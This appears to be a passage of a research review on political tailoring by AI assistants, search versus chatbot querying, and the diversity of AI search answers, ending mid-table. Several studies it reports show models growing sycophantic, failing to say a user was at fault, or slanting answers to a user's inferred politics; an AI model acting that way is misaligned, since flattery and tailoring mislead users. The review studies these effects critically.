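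CITP found no comparable change in sources. One likely reason is that few people tell ChatGPT which publishers they like. Hagar also tested a memory on its own, while a memory in a real account competes with everything else ChatGPT has stored. But his test may have understated the effect, because he fixed the search results, so memory couldn't influence the search itself.

### Can a model work out someone's politics from ordinary chats?

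People who never discuss politics with a chatbot might still reveal their political views over time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with 38 American students in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the study behind MIT's distinction between agreement and perspective sycophancy. For two weeks, the students used a GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot built for the study for whatever they would normally ask an AI. They sent an average of 90 messages each, mostly about topics such as coursework, health and cooking. Two models then read each student's history and described the student's politics.

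Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Those figures are high given how little political talk there was, but people can easily accept a vague description as somewhat accurate. The models were also told to infer as much as possible, so they might not make the same guess when answering an ordinary question.

The next test was closer to ordinary use. The models explained one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as abortion, taxes and immigration, once with the student's history and once without it. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had described the student's politics very accurately. Those explanations matched students' views better, by a quarter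 to half a point, than explanations did when the model had declined to guess. A history therefore seems to tilt political answers only if the model can infer the user's politics from it.

Agreement with users on personal matters followed a different pattern. Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and measured how often models failed to suggest the writer was at fault. A short memory profile condensed from a student's chats raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain much of the difference. Neither the profile nor the full chats significantly affected GPT-5.1.

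Unrelated text also made some models more agreeable. When Jain and colleagues replaced a student's history with invented conversations about other subjects, agreement rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. Some of what looks like tailoring in a long chat could therefore be a general increase in agreement, regardless of the user.

### When the opinions are certain to be in memory

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested ChatGPT with political opinions stored in memory. Its eight questions didn't mention the subjects of those opinions, such as abortion, guns, DEI and vaccines, so any tailoring had to extend to new subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested better education to all three accounts. For the user with Republican views in memory, it recommended teaching national history and shared values, while for the user with Democratic views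 it recommended money for public schools and free or affordable college. When the same Republican views were in custom instructions, it also proposed finishing physical barriers on the border.

Other answers barely changed. The accounts got much the same scientific news, the choice of general news showed no link to the accounts' politics, and explanations of how climate change affects the world were close to identical. Chatbots show a similar pattern when users state their opinions directly, adapting more on questions of value than on questions of fact.

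The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. By this measure, the Republican user's answers with memory were 0.24 similar to the Democratic user's and 0.23 similar to the answers given when the same Republican views were in custom instructions. If politics had been the main influence on the wording, the two Republican sets should have been more alike. The researchers also collected only one answer to most questions in each condition, so chance and formatting could account for much of the variation. The border proposal is a striking example of possible tailoring, but the study can't show how often tailoring happens.

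### Why scripted users get larger shifts

The effects become easier to compare as a share of each study's full scale:

| Study | What the model had to go on | Average shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 13 models | A political profile and a stated opinion | 3.8–7.1 out of 20 | 19–36% |
| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on abortion | Strong opinions in the same chat | 1.8 out of 10 | 18% |
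| Hagar, six models | One memory: the user is a Republican | 0.125 out of 2 | 6% |
| CITP, ChatGPT | Whatever the account contained | about 0.08 out of 6 | about 1% |

The scales measure different things, so only the rough order is informative. Part of the difference in results comes from the questions. Timoneda asked whether abortion should be legal, which invites the model to take a side. CITP mostly asked for information, such as where the candidates stood, and accurate answers to those questions can vary less between users.

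The users also differ. Timoneda's figure comes from people with strong views who had just spent several messages explaining them. CITP's participants were whoever signed up, and any political remarks they had made might have been months old.

The rest of the explanation is that an average includes all the answers that memory never touched:

average shift = share of answers affected × shift in those answers

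If memory supplied something political for one answer in ten and moved that answer by 0.8 points, the average shift would be 0.08 points, about what CITP found. The average would be the same if memory moved every answer by 0.08 points. In the first case, a small group of users gets answers with a noticeable slant and everyone else gets the standard answer. In the second, everyone gets a slant too small to notice.

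The first case seems more likely. Political memories were rare in the donated accounts, and among Jain's students the answers shifted only when the model could accurately infer their politics. CITP asked its participants how they use ChatGPT, so its fuller report could test this by checking whether the tilt is concentrated among those who discuss politics with it.

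## Do people ask more one-sided questions in a chat than in a search box?

People probably do, but the evidence is limited. In the one experiment that compared the two directly, chatbot users asked more questions that leaned towards their own side. Search users typed more neutral queries but then tended to click on articles they agreed with, so the two groups may have read about equally one-sided material.

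People who ask one-sided questions can get different information even if the assistant doesn't tailor its answers. If one person asks about the benefits of nuclear power and another asks about its dangers, an assistant that knows nothing about either will still give them different answers. An audit that has every scripted user ask the same question can't detect this.

### A search box and two chatbots

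In a 2024 study, Sharma and colleagues gave each of 115 Americans one of three topics: universal health care, student debt relief, or federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants first rated their support for or opposition to the policy on a six-point scale with no midpoint. They then had to search at least three times and write 50 to 100 words on the topic.

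Forty people used a conventional search box, 38 used a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, and participants on average saw no bias in any of the systems.

Coders who didn't know which system a person had used then sorted all 391 queries by whether they agreed with that person's view, disagreed with it or took no side. This gave each person a "confirmatory query" score:

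confirmatory query score = (agreeing queries − disagreeing queries) / all queries

Suppose someone who supports the funding asks four questions, two about its benefits, one about its drawbacks, and one about how many sanctuary cities there are. The score is (2 − 1) / 4, or 25%. A person who asks only neutral questions, or asks equally about both sides, scores 0.

| | Search box | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
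|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory query score | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude shift towards the original view | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| One-sidedness of the essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Agreement gap between two articles | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Trust gap between two articles | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Both chatbots differed significantly from the search box on the query score. The links to sources made no difference, perhaps because people clicked on fewer than one link every two sessions. Chat users asked about 3.5 questions each, so a score of 15% means roughly one extra agreeing question for every two people.

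Even in the chats, most questions took no side. On average, 20% agreed with the user's view and 5% disagreed. (The paper gives these as averages for all participants, but the difference of 15.0 points fits only the chatbot without links.)

People's attitudes and essays did not differ significantly between the systems. At the end, participants read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it, and rated them on five-point scales. The gap between their agreement with the two articles was about twice as wide among chat users as among search-box users. The gap in trust was also wider among chat users, but the difference was significant only for the chatbot with sources.

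Sharma and colleagues attribute these gaps to the one-sided questions. But they randomly assigned which system people used, not which questions they asked, so any other difference between the systems could be responsible. For example, the search-box users had just opened several articles that opposed their view, whereas the chat users had mostly read summaries.

### When the chatbot takes a side

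In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased the chatbot towards or against each user's view. They instructed it to favour the side it was assigned and had it retrieve only neutral documents and documents from that side. They recruited 148 new people for these two versions and reused the 75 chat users from the first experiment as the neutral group. The total of 223 matches the paper's participant table, but its introduction gives 213.

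| Chatbot | Confirmatory query score | Attitude shift | One-sidedness of the essay | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the user | 42.9% | 0.27 | 51.7% | 2.44 |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 0.00 | 34.8% | 1.84 |
| Biased against the user | 12.3% | 0.08 | 15.6% | 1.51 |

The rise from 15.6% to 42.9% is the clearest result in either experiment. The chatbot may have prompted some of these questions. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer. But people seem to have followed the chatbot's suggestions mainly when these matched their existing views. If they had followed every suggestion, the opposing version should have lowered the score by a similar amount, but it hardly lowered it at all.

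Users also found it harder to notice a bias in their favour than one against them. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the opposing chatbot rated theirs as significantly more biased against them, but users of the agreeable chatbot didn't rate theirs as significantly more biased towards them.

The agreeable chatbot's other effects are less certain. Compared with the neutral version, its effects on attitudes, essays and trust all had p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, which Sharma and colleagues count as partial support but many researchers would call inconclusive. The reused neutral group is another weakness. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the neutral chatbot and the biased ones, so the groups could have differed from the start.

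The paper also reports coding 265 new queries in this experiment, but its averages imply about 557. The reused participants had asked 265 queries in the first experiment, so the authors probably reported the wrong count.

### Did the search box hide people's views?

Keywords leave little room for an opinion. A supporter or an opponent might type "student loan forgiveness" into a search box, and the query would count as neutral. In the chat, one participant called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy" and asked whether that was the real issue. The same person, with the same attitude, could have typed keywords into the search box and scored 0.

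Search-box users could also favour their own side when choosing which articles to open. On average they clicked on 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that didn't. Applying the query formula to these clicks gives (4.48 − 3.28) / (4.48 + 3.28), or about 15%, almost the same as the score for chat users' questions.

Chat users, who didn't have to choose between articles, spent an average of 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that disagreed. That gives a score of about 19%, though some of the difference may be because their questions produced more agreeing answers. The search score counts clicks and the chat score counts seconds, so the two aren't strictly comparable, and both leave out neutral material. Still, they suggest that what people chose to read was about as one-sided with the search box as with the chatbots. That would explain why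 the essays were equally one-sided, but not why chat users responded more favourably to the article on their side.

The experiment's search box was also less capable than a modern search engine. It looked for words that sounded like the ones in the query, whereas the chatbot searched by meaning. People who type full questions into Google might reveal as much of their opinion there as in a chat.

The scores are also imprecise because people asked few questions. Search-box users averaged 3.15 queries, barely above the required three. If someone asks three questions, changing one from neutral to agreeing raises their score by 33 points. The difference between the systems is statistically significant, but its size could easily change with a longer task or different topics.

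### Narrow questions on Google and ChatGPT

Search keywords can reveal an opinion. After the 2020 US presidential election, Google users in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the equivalent phrases about Biden, with a correlation of 0.53 with the Republican vote share. Leung and Urminsky (2025) use this example to introduce 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They use "narrow search effect" to mean that people's beliefs influence the words they search for, and that search tools designed to return the most relevant results then supply information that leaves those beliefs unchanged.

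In one study, 768 people wrote a Google search term on each of six subjects, such as crime rates, nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine. Between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided, depending on the subject. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so most of the one-sidedness seems to be unintentional.

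Leung and Urminsky then tested whether the wording mattered by randomly assigning people to opposite searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Random assignment should have given the two groups similar beliefs on average at the start. After they searched Google, their beliefs about nuclear energy differed by 1.39 standard deviations. The difference was 0.54 for future gas prices and 0.29 for future crime rates.

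In a similar study with ChatGPT-3.5, the differences were 0.50 for nuclear energy and 0.53 for both gas prices and crime rates, even though ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the opposing view. The paper's figure for caffeine, 0.1, is probably a misprint, because a difference that small would not have been significant with so few people. A one-sided question can therefore matter with either kind of system. But the researchers chose the questions, so the ChatGPT study can't show whether people ask narrower questions in a chat.

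The effect is smaller when people choose their own words. In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term, and the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterwards slightly less strongly among those given the set term, with a slope of 0.55 compared with 0.64. Among people who used their own term, the direction of the wording accounted for only about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs, because most people kept much of what they had believed whatever they typed.

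A search tool can broaden a narrowly worded query before running it. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing didn't do this consistently, and opposite searches about caffeine still led people to different beliefs.

The tool can also broaden the answer. In one study, 793 people each wrote a question about how age affects mental ability. One version of a chatbot gave the most relevant answer, while another was told to cover several perspectives. The broader answers left people with more positive beliefs about ageing, and people found them just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky caution that broader results may change beliefs less on polarized political topics, where people have stronger reasons to resist information they dislike.

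Current assistants have more control over their searches than the chatbot that Sharma and colleagues built, which searched its documents for passages close in meaning to the user's query. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that assistants on four major platforms differed in how often they searched and how they worded their queries, which became increasingly specific. One assistant may therefore put a user's leading question into neutral words before searching, while another may use words as one-sided as the user's.

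No one appears to have repeated the comparison between a search box and a chat with assistants like these. The 2024 results may still describe how people phrase their questions, but they are a poor guide to what a current assistant would retrieve in response.

### When people don't know what to ask for

People can also search too narrowly because they don't know what is available. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) reports an experiment from March and April 2026 in which 362 residents of New York and New Jersey looked for an event they would like to attend. They searched a catalogue of about 4,000 events in New York City, and some won tickets to the event they chose, which gave participants a reason to search properly.

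One group searched for events with a text box and menus for date and event type, a second used only a chatbot, and a third had both the menus and a chatbot. The three broad types of event were music, sports, and arts and theatre. The chatbot-only group searched an average of 1.10 of these types, compared with 1.87 for the menu group and 1.62 for the group with both. The chatbot-only group also made about twice as many searches for things the catalogue didn't contain as the menu group did. One chatbot user asked for food-related events, which weren't among the types listed in the menu.

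Allu and Kagan call this an "echo chamber" because the chatbot returned only the kinds of event that users already had in mind. People missed whole categories because nothing on the screen reminded them that those categories existed, not because they wanted to avoid disagreement. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate's tax plans might never learn that the candidate's record on housing is also in dispute.

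The result was much the same with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but those models only worded the replies. A separate model, the same for everyone, turned each message into a search query. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more capable assistant would suggest things the user hadn't thought of.

The finding is also stronger evidence about menus than about search boxes, because almost everyone with menus used them and only 3% relied on text alone. Switching from music to sports took one click, whereas a chatbot user had to write a new request. A conventional search engine also opens with an empty box, although its results may include headlines on subjects the user didn't ask about. The third group, which had both menus and a chatbot, may be the most useful comparison for political questions. People in that group searched far more widely than people with a chatbot alone, so an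 assistant that displayed the main positions in a debate might prevent some of the narrowing.

### What people type in real chats

All of these experiments gave people a task. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, instead looked at what people ask when no researcher has set the subject, using language models to classify 4.30 million logged conversations from 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that includes help with government forms. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar share, 3.5%, among 42,300 conversations from the United States.

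Most of the political messages were practical. In Zu's data, 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% involved writing or editing, and 12% involved processing a document. Only 9% expressed an opinion or argued for one. The share of political conversations in which the user stated a position varied with the source of the logs:

| Source of the conversations | Political conversations with a stated position |
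|---|---|
| Public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to release their chats | 8.2% |
| A site for comparing models | 10.6% |
| Conversations that users had chosen to share by link | 27.8% |

The last figure is probably high because people share conversations they want others to see. The first two suggest that in about nine in ten political conversations, the user states no opinion for the assistant to echo. This supports Matthews' view that few people give chatbots much context, though users who had agreed to have their conversations published may have shared less than they otherwise would.

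A question can be one-sided without stating a position. Sharma and colleagues give "What are the benefits of giving federal funding to sanctuary cities?" as an example of an agreeing query from a supporter. In Zu's classification, it would probably count as a request for information with no stated position. So the 65% of messages that asked for information could contain many leading questions or very few.

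People also state opinions more often at certain times. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Among US users, the share of political conversations with a stated position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the language became more hostile. Users elsewhere showed no clear change. The increase also appeared in political conversations that weren't about the election. Users may therefore give assistants more opinions to echo, on many subjects, just after a major divisive event.

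Questions may narrow as a conversation goes on. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, analysed more than 200,000 ChatGPT conversations from the same public logs that supplied most of Zu's data. The range of meaning in users' messages fell by 4.6% between the first message and about the seventieth. Users often asked follow-up questions based on what ChatGPT had just told them. When its answer ranged more widely, the next message tended to do so too, but the link was very small. These findings don't concern political sides. A person who stays on one subject for seventy messages may also just be working through a long task.

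Yu and colleagues also estimate that 79% of what people typed was unlike anything they would put into a search engine. Much of that was fiction, role-play, image requests and editing, so the figure doesn't show that people were asking about politics in new ways. To learn whether people's questions favour their own side more in a chat than in a search box, researchers would need to compare political questions in these logs with searches from the same period. Yu and colleagues point out that no public dataset allows this comparison.

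## Do AI answers show people a narrower or a wider range than search results?

An AI answer usually covers about as many points as a page of search results, and in one large experiment AI answers widened the range of topics readers saw. But on a disputed question, an AI answer often gives one verdict, while a list of links may show the disagreement. Researchers collected most of this evidence without personalization, so it provides little information about the effects of tailored answers.

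### What conventional search showed

Search results differed modestly between users. In the audit by Hannak and colleagues, personalization changed about 12% of Google results. According to later research on news summarized in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), conventional search drew heavily on a few popular outlets, whatever the user's identity or settings. Google also tended to show more left-leaning sources to users of all political leanings. Results did vary with the political leaning of the queries themselves.

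*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) included a small check on personalization. One of the researchers ran 100 searches from a signed-in Chrome profile while software ran the same searches without one. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), the researcher's links matched the software's at 0.79, and two sets collected by the software matched each other at 0.81. For AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its links, both figures were 0.67. Personalization therefore appears to have had almost no effect on these results, although a test of one account and 100 mostly non-political searches can't rule it out for other people.

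With search results, users still had to choose which links to open. Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google Search showed them. Lee and colleagues take up that study's distinction between articles shown and articles opened. An AI answer gives people information before they choose a link, so clicks no longer record everything they have seen.

### The Washington Post experiment

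The Washington Post tested AI answers on 37,561 readers of its website from October 1 to November 7, 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. The newspaper randomly assigned readers to one of two groups when they first searched the site. One group of 26,639 readers saw a ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the same kind of list. Both groups searched the same archive.

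Lee and colleagues used a topic model, software that groups articles by subject, to describe each article as a mixture of 58 topics. An article that is 60% about politics and 40% about economics adds 0.6 to a reader's total for politics and 0.4 for economics. They gave each AI answer the average mixture of the articles it cites and counted it as much as one opened article. "Shared information" means the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the links-only group.

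To measure the range of topics, Lee and colleagues used the effective number of topics:

effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of a person's reading that goes to each topic. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics has an effective number of 4. Someone who spends 70% of their reading on one topic and 10% on each of the other three has an effective number of only about 2.6.

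| | Links only | With AI answers | With AI answers, counting only opened articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

With AI answers, shared information per reader rose by 69%, while reading also spread to less popular topics. Both could happen because total consumption, as Lee and colleagues measured it, rose by 82%. Readers also searched 29% more often.

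As the last column shows, the increase in shared information depends largely on counting a displayed answer as something the reader consumed. AI answers account for 98% of the increase. When only opened articles are counted, shared information reached slightly fewer readers than it did with links alone.

Answers were also much shorter than articles, adding an average of 126 words per reader, compared with 1,827 words in the articles that the same readers opened. When Lee and colleagues gave an answer half the weight of an article, the increase in shared information fell from 69% to about 35%. By a rough calculation from their figures, an answer was about a tenth as long as an article, and giving it a tenth of the weight would leave an increase of about 8%. But readers don't seem to have ignored the answers, since their time on search pages rose from 105 to 167 seconds. Their time on articles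 also rose slightly.

The increase in the range of topics is also less certain than it looks. The figures of 4.58 and 5.55 include only readers who had at least two articles or answers, about 30% of the links-only group and 61% of the other group. The gap remained when Lee and colleagues drew two items at random for each of these readers (3.71 against 4.67). But an answer that cites five articles will tend to look more varied than a single article, even if it has only a sentence on each. Refitting the topic model also reduced the increase from 0.97 to 0.32. The move away from the most popular topics is better supported, because it also appeared in the articles people opened.

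Lee and colleagues also compared pairs of readers and found more overlap with AI answers. A pair scored zero if either person had no measured reading, and only about 60% of the links-only group had any, compared with 89% of the group with AI answers. Among pairs where both people had some measured reading, AI answers raised similarity when each article counted as a mixture of topics but lowered it when each counted as a single topic. The clearest finding is therefore that AI answers showed some news to people who would otherwise have opened none.

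None of these measures captures viewpoints, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overlap in topics doesn't mean the readers saw the same facts or opinions. Both groups also read the same newspaper, which limits how much their information could differ.

Lee and colleagues don't describe tailoring answers to individual readers. Their experiment therefore supports Matthews' argument that a chatbot without much context gives people more in common, but it doesn't test the fragmentation view, which concerns chatbots that have that context.

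The design raises some smaller doubts. The Post didn't disclose how it assigned readers to the two groups or what split it intended, and the proportion who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

### Different sources, with no clear narrowing

Outside a single newspaper's archive, AI answers can also draw on different publishers. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. Google produced an AI Overview for 51.5% of the queries that came from a sample of real searches. The researchers compared sources with the Jaccard similarity:

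similarity = sources in both lists / distinct sources in the two lists combined

The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and Google's own links, 0.16 between Gemini and Google's links, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. Two lists of nine links with three in common contain 15 different links, so they score 3/15, or 0.2. Chance can't explain differences this large, because repeating a search on the same system gave higher similarities of 0.78 for Google's links, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

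Conventional search engines also differ from each other. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's links overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with either AI system's sources (0.21 and 0.23). Someone who switched from Google to Bing would therefore have seen at least as many new sources as someone who switched to Gemini. But few people used Bing, so most searchers still had Google's results in common.

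Gemini cited less popular websites more often than Google search did. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied 27.9% of Gemini's links, compared with 37.8% for Google search and 36.5% for AI Overviews. But Gemini never cited the New York Times, CNN, the BBC or Reuters, all of which block the software that Google uses to collect material for Gemini. A person who relied on Gemini would therefore see more small publishers but miss some of the outlets that other people are most likely to have read.

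*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern using 11,000 older Google queries. GPT-4o mini with web search cited a median of three sources, while Google returned nine or ten links. GPT's 100 most-cited websites overlapped by only 25% with Google's top 100. GPT relied more than Google on encyclopedias and news outlets and almost never cited social media, whereas Reddit appeared in Google's links for 42% of queries. GPT's answers would offer a narrower range of views if the missing forum posts contained views that the encyclopedias left out, but counting websites can't show whether they did.

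Huang and colleagues use the term "answer bubble" for the different accounts that different systems give in response to the same query. An answer bubble depends on which product someone uses, not on who they are, so it would divide people politically only if, for instance, Democrats and Republicans preferred different assistants. Language could divide people more sharply. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews for Chinese and English queries and found almost no overlap in the sources they displayed, with a similarity of 0.034 even when both sets came from Google.

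Studies disagree about whether AI answers cite better sources than search results, and the answer probably depends on the subject. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% for Google's links and 15.0% for Gemini. The first two figures are close, and only about half of the sources had a rating. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 overviews and found that their sources were more credible than the first page of links beside them. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers, while Google's links included more universities and government services.

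AI citations also tend to concentrate on certain websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Their citations had a Gini coefficient of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means every website is cited equally often and values near 1 mean a single website gets almost all the citations. But conventional search also favours a few outlets, so we can't conclude from this figure alone that AI search is narrower.

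On Google, the text of an answer probably matters far more than the sources it lists, because few people open them. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew study in which people clicked on Google's ordinary links about half as often when a summary appeared, and on the summary's sources in only 1% of visits. By contrast, readers at The Washington Post opened a cited article after 14% of searches.

### One answer in place of ten results

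For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues sent 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping and other subjects to Google and five AI search systems in September 2025. A language model listed the main concepts for each query and checked which ones each system mentioned. On average, Google's first ten results covered 78% of a query's main concepts, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%.

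By this measure, the AI answers were about as broad as the links, but they didn't always mention the same concepts. On the queries where the systems agreed least, which were often ambiguous or incomplete, Google's links covered 67% of the concepts and AI Overviews covered 55%. For the links, the researchers counted only concepts in the titles and short extracts on the results page, so someone who opened the links would have found more.

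Kirsten and colleagues found a bigger difference when they asked yes-or-no questions. About 55% of the AI answers were yes, 19% were no and 26% were mixed. When the researchers labelled each of Google's ten results separately, all ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions. They conclude that a list of links spreads disagreement over several results, while an AI system resolves it into one answer.

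That conclusion is reasonable, but the 16% exaggerates the contrast. If each result had an 85% chance of matching the main answer, all ten would match only about 20% of the time, even though readers would see near-consensus. The questions also weren't mainly political. One asked whether two parts of Spain share a border, so a mix of yes and no answers would mean that some results were wrong, not that they offered a range of views.

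The single answer can also change. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated these questions five minutes later, 9% to 27% of the answers switched between yes, no and mixed, depending on the system and its settings. Small changes in wording also altered the sources. When Grossman and colleagues repeated a search unchanged, the overlap between the two lists of sources was 0.69 for AI Overviews. Edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's" lowered it to 0.49. For Google's links, the overlap fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

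Two neighbours may therefore read opposite answers to the same question even if the system knows nothing about them. Such differences reduce what people have in common, but they don't follow party lines, so they wouldn't by themselves push Democrats and Republicans apart.

### Do loaded questions get one-sided answers?

When people ask leading questions, their wording tends to follow their politics, and AI search systems often give one-sided answers to such questions. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these systems in August 2025 with 168 questions on subjects from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. Many questions assumed a position, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An AI judge classed each statement in an answer as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer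 counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side.

GPT-5 with web search gave one-sided answers to 70% of the questions, and Perplexity's ordinary search did so for over 83%. The companies' "deep research" modes, which search many times and write long reports, weren't reliably better, with rates from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research mode why bottled water should be banned, it mainly gave reasons for a ban. When they asked why it shouldn't be banned, the report argued that bottled water has a smaller environmental footprint than other packaged drinks and protects people whose tap water is unsafe.

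These rates probably overstate the problem. The formula also counts an answer with only neutral statements as one-sided. This could have inflated Copilot's score in particular, since the judge found only 13% of its statements relevant to the question. Also, when a person asks for reasons to ban something, a one-sided answer does what they asked.

The study didn't test the same questions on a conventional search engine, so it can't show that AI search is worse. Opposite Google searches also left Leung and Urminsky's participants with different beliefs. Still, the bottled-water reports clearly show that two people can receive opposing accounts without any personalization, and people may ask more of these questions in a chat than in a search box.

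Neutral questions can also get a yes-or-no answer. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?" Of the AI Overviews that appeared, 33.4% opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Questions answered this way included whether governments should reform immigration laws and whether people should eat less meat to limit global warming. The rest of the overview might still give both sides.

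A verdict like this narrows what each person sees, but it doesn't divide people if everyone gets the same one. It is closer to the danger Mihm and others describe, in which a whole society hears the conventional view. With leading questions, both sides of the argument still circulate across the public as a whole, but among different people.

AI answers may also sound more certain when they draw on a search. In Huang and colleagues' data, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of AI Overviews. Some of this difference could be justified, since there is less reason to hedge after looking something up.

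### Do different models give the same answers?

If every model gives much the same answer, it matters less which one people use. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between two different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

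High similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how alike two different answers to the same prompt would normally be. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly respond to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for treating answers as convergent. Answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also repeat each other.

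Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors, calculated in the same way as the effective number of topics, was 1.86.

These prompts reveal little about politics. A model that always answers them with a river may not give a consistent answer on abortion, and Timoneda's assistants clearly differed on that question. Models do seem to converge on well-established facts, as most of Timoneda's did on climate change. The evidence that models agree is therefore stronger for settled facts than for questions of value.

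### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people whose politics are known to use search results alone, an AI that doesn't tailor its answers, or an AI that can use their saved memories and past chats. Participants would type their own questions, because preset questions would hide the effect of any leading questions they would normally ask. The researchers would record what each person saw and opened, then code the arguments and facts by the side they support.

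Each existing study lacks part of the design needed to answer this question. The Washington Post experiment randomly assigned real readers but measured topics. Mochizuki and colleagues varied the user's profile but didn't measure the publishers' politics. Hagar varied the memory but held the search results fixed.

The analysis would also have to separate pairs of people from the same party and pairs from opposite parties:

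party gap = overlap within parties − overlap between parties

Suppose, using invented numbers, that with search results alone, people see 50% of the same arguments as members of their own party and 40% of the same arguments as members of the other. With tailored answers, the figures are 70% and 40%. Overlap between the parties hasn't changed, and the party gap has tripled from 10 points to 30. But if same-party and cross-party pairs are equally common, average overlap rises from 45% to 55%, which could be mistaken for more common ground between the parties.

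Researchers could build such a test on CITP's browser extension. They would need to add a group that sees only search results, let participants write the questions, and score the arguments in each answer as well as its overall slant.

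## Do agreeable answers change what people believe?

A short conversation with a chatbot told to agree can make people's political views slightly more extreme and more confident, although one experiment found no such effect. Ordinary assistants haven't clearly had this effect. Chatbots change opinions much more when they openly argue against them, but this is a separate effect and can work in the opposite direction.

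A conversation can harden a view the person already holds, pull the person towards the chatbot's own slant, or correct a factual mistake. Suppose two people rate their support for rent control at 70 and 30 out of 100, and that any conversation moves a person by 5 points. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the chatbot does | Supporter (70 before) | Opponent (30 before) | Gap (40 before) |
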